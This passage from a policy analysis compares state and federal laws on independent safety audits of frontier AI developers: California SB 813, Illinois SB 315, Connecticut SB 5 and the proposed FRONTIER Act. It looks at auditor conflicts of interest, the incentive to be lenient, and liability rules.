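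An earlier version of the bill would have made it harder to sue a developer whose model had a certificate. Courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The change gives companies less reason to seek an evaluation, but also less reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

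Illinois went further in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts the act, which requires an independent audit, with similar laws in California and New York, which do not.

The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the audit's results. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act's definitions do not explain. It presumably covers shares, but it is unclear whether it covers a large contract for other services, such as the business between Accenture and Anthropic. The audit clause also does not require a developer to change auditors after a set number of years.

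The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, which reduces the developer's power over access. But the developer can still replace the auditor the following year. The auditor also checks only whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own published safety framework, and does not directly judge whether the models are safe. This leaves the auditor less room to favor a client, but a developer with a weak framework could still get a good report.

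Connecticut's pilot program is due to run from July 2027 to June 2030. The state Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), written before the bill passed, describes how the state would approve the organizations but gives no rule on who pays them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* confirms that the governor signed the bill.

A company in the pilot can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, so it could benefit from a lenient verifier. As a safeguard, the state can withdraw its approval of a verifier if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

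The *FRONTIER Act* would set up the most detailed system. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the bipartisan bill, which was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. A developer would need a licensed verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the developer was doing enough to reduce catastrophic risks. A wider group of developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

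The bill bans paying compliance auditors based on results, but its section on verifiers contains no such ban. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, including requirements to report where their money comes from. To get a license, an applicant would also have to show its independence from the AI industry, but the bill does not explain how a verifier that earns all its income from AI developers could do so.

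Other parts of the bill would change what a verifier risks by being lenient. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The government could order another assessment to check the findings. A verifier could lose its license if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. In the inequality, the extra checks would raise p, the chance of exposure, while the immunity would reduce L, the loss that follows.

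Freedman and Hadfield support the bill because it would create a market for independent verification and build expertise outside the developers. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for such a system. LawAI objects that verifiers would have a financial reason to relax their standards because the developers would be their customers. The experience of the rating agencies, which the SEC supervised, supports that concern. Federal verifiers' ability to resist the same pressure would depend largely on rules that the Commerce Department has yet to write.

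The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how independent the verifiers were. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risks, and lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets.
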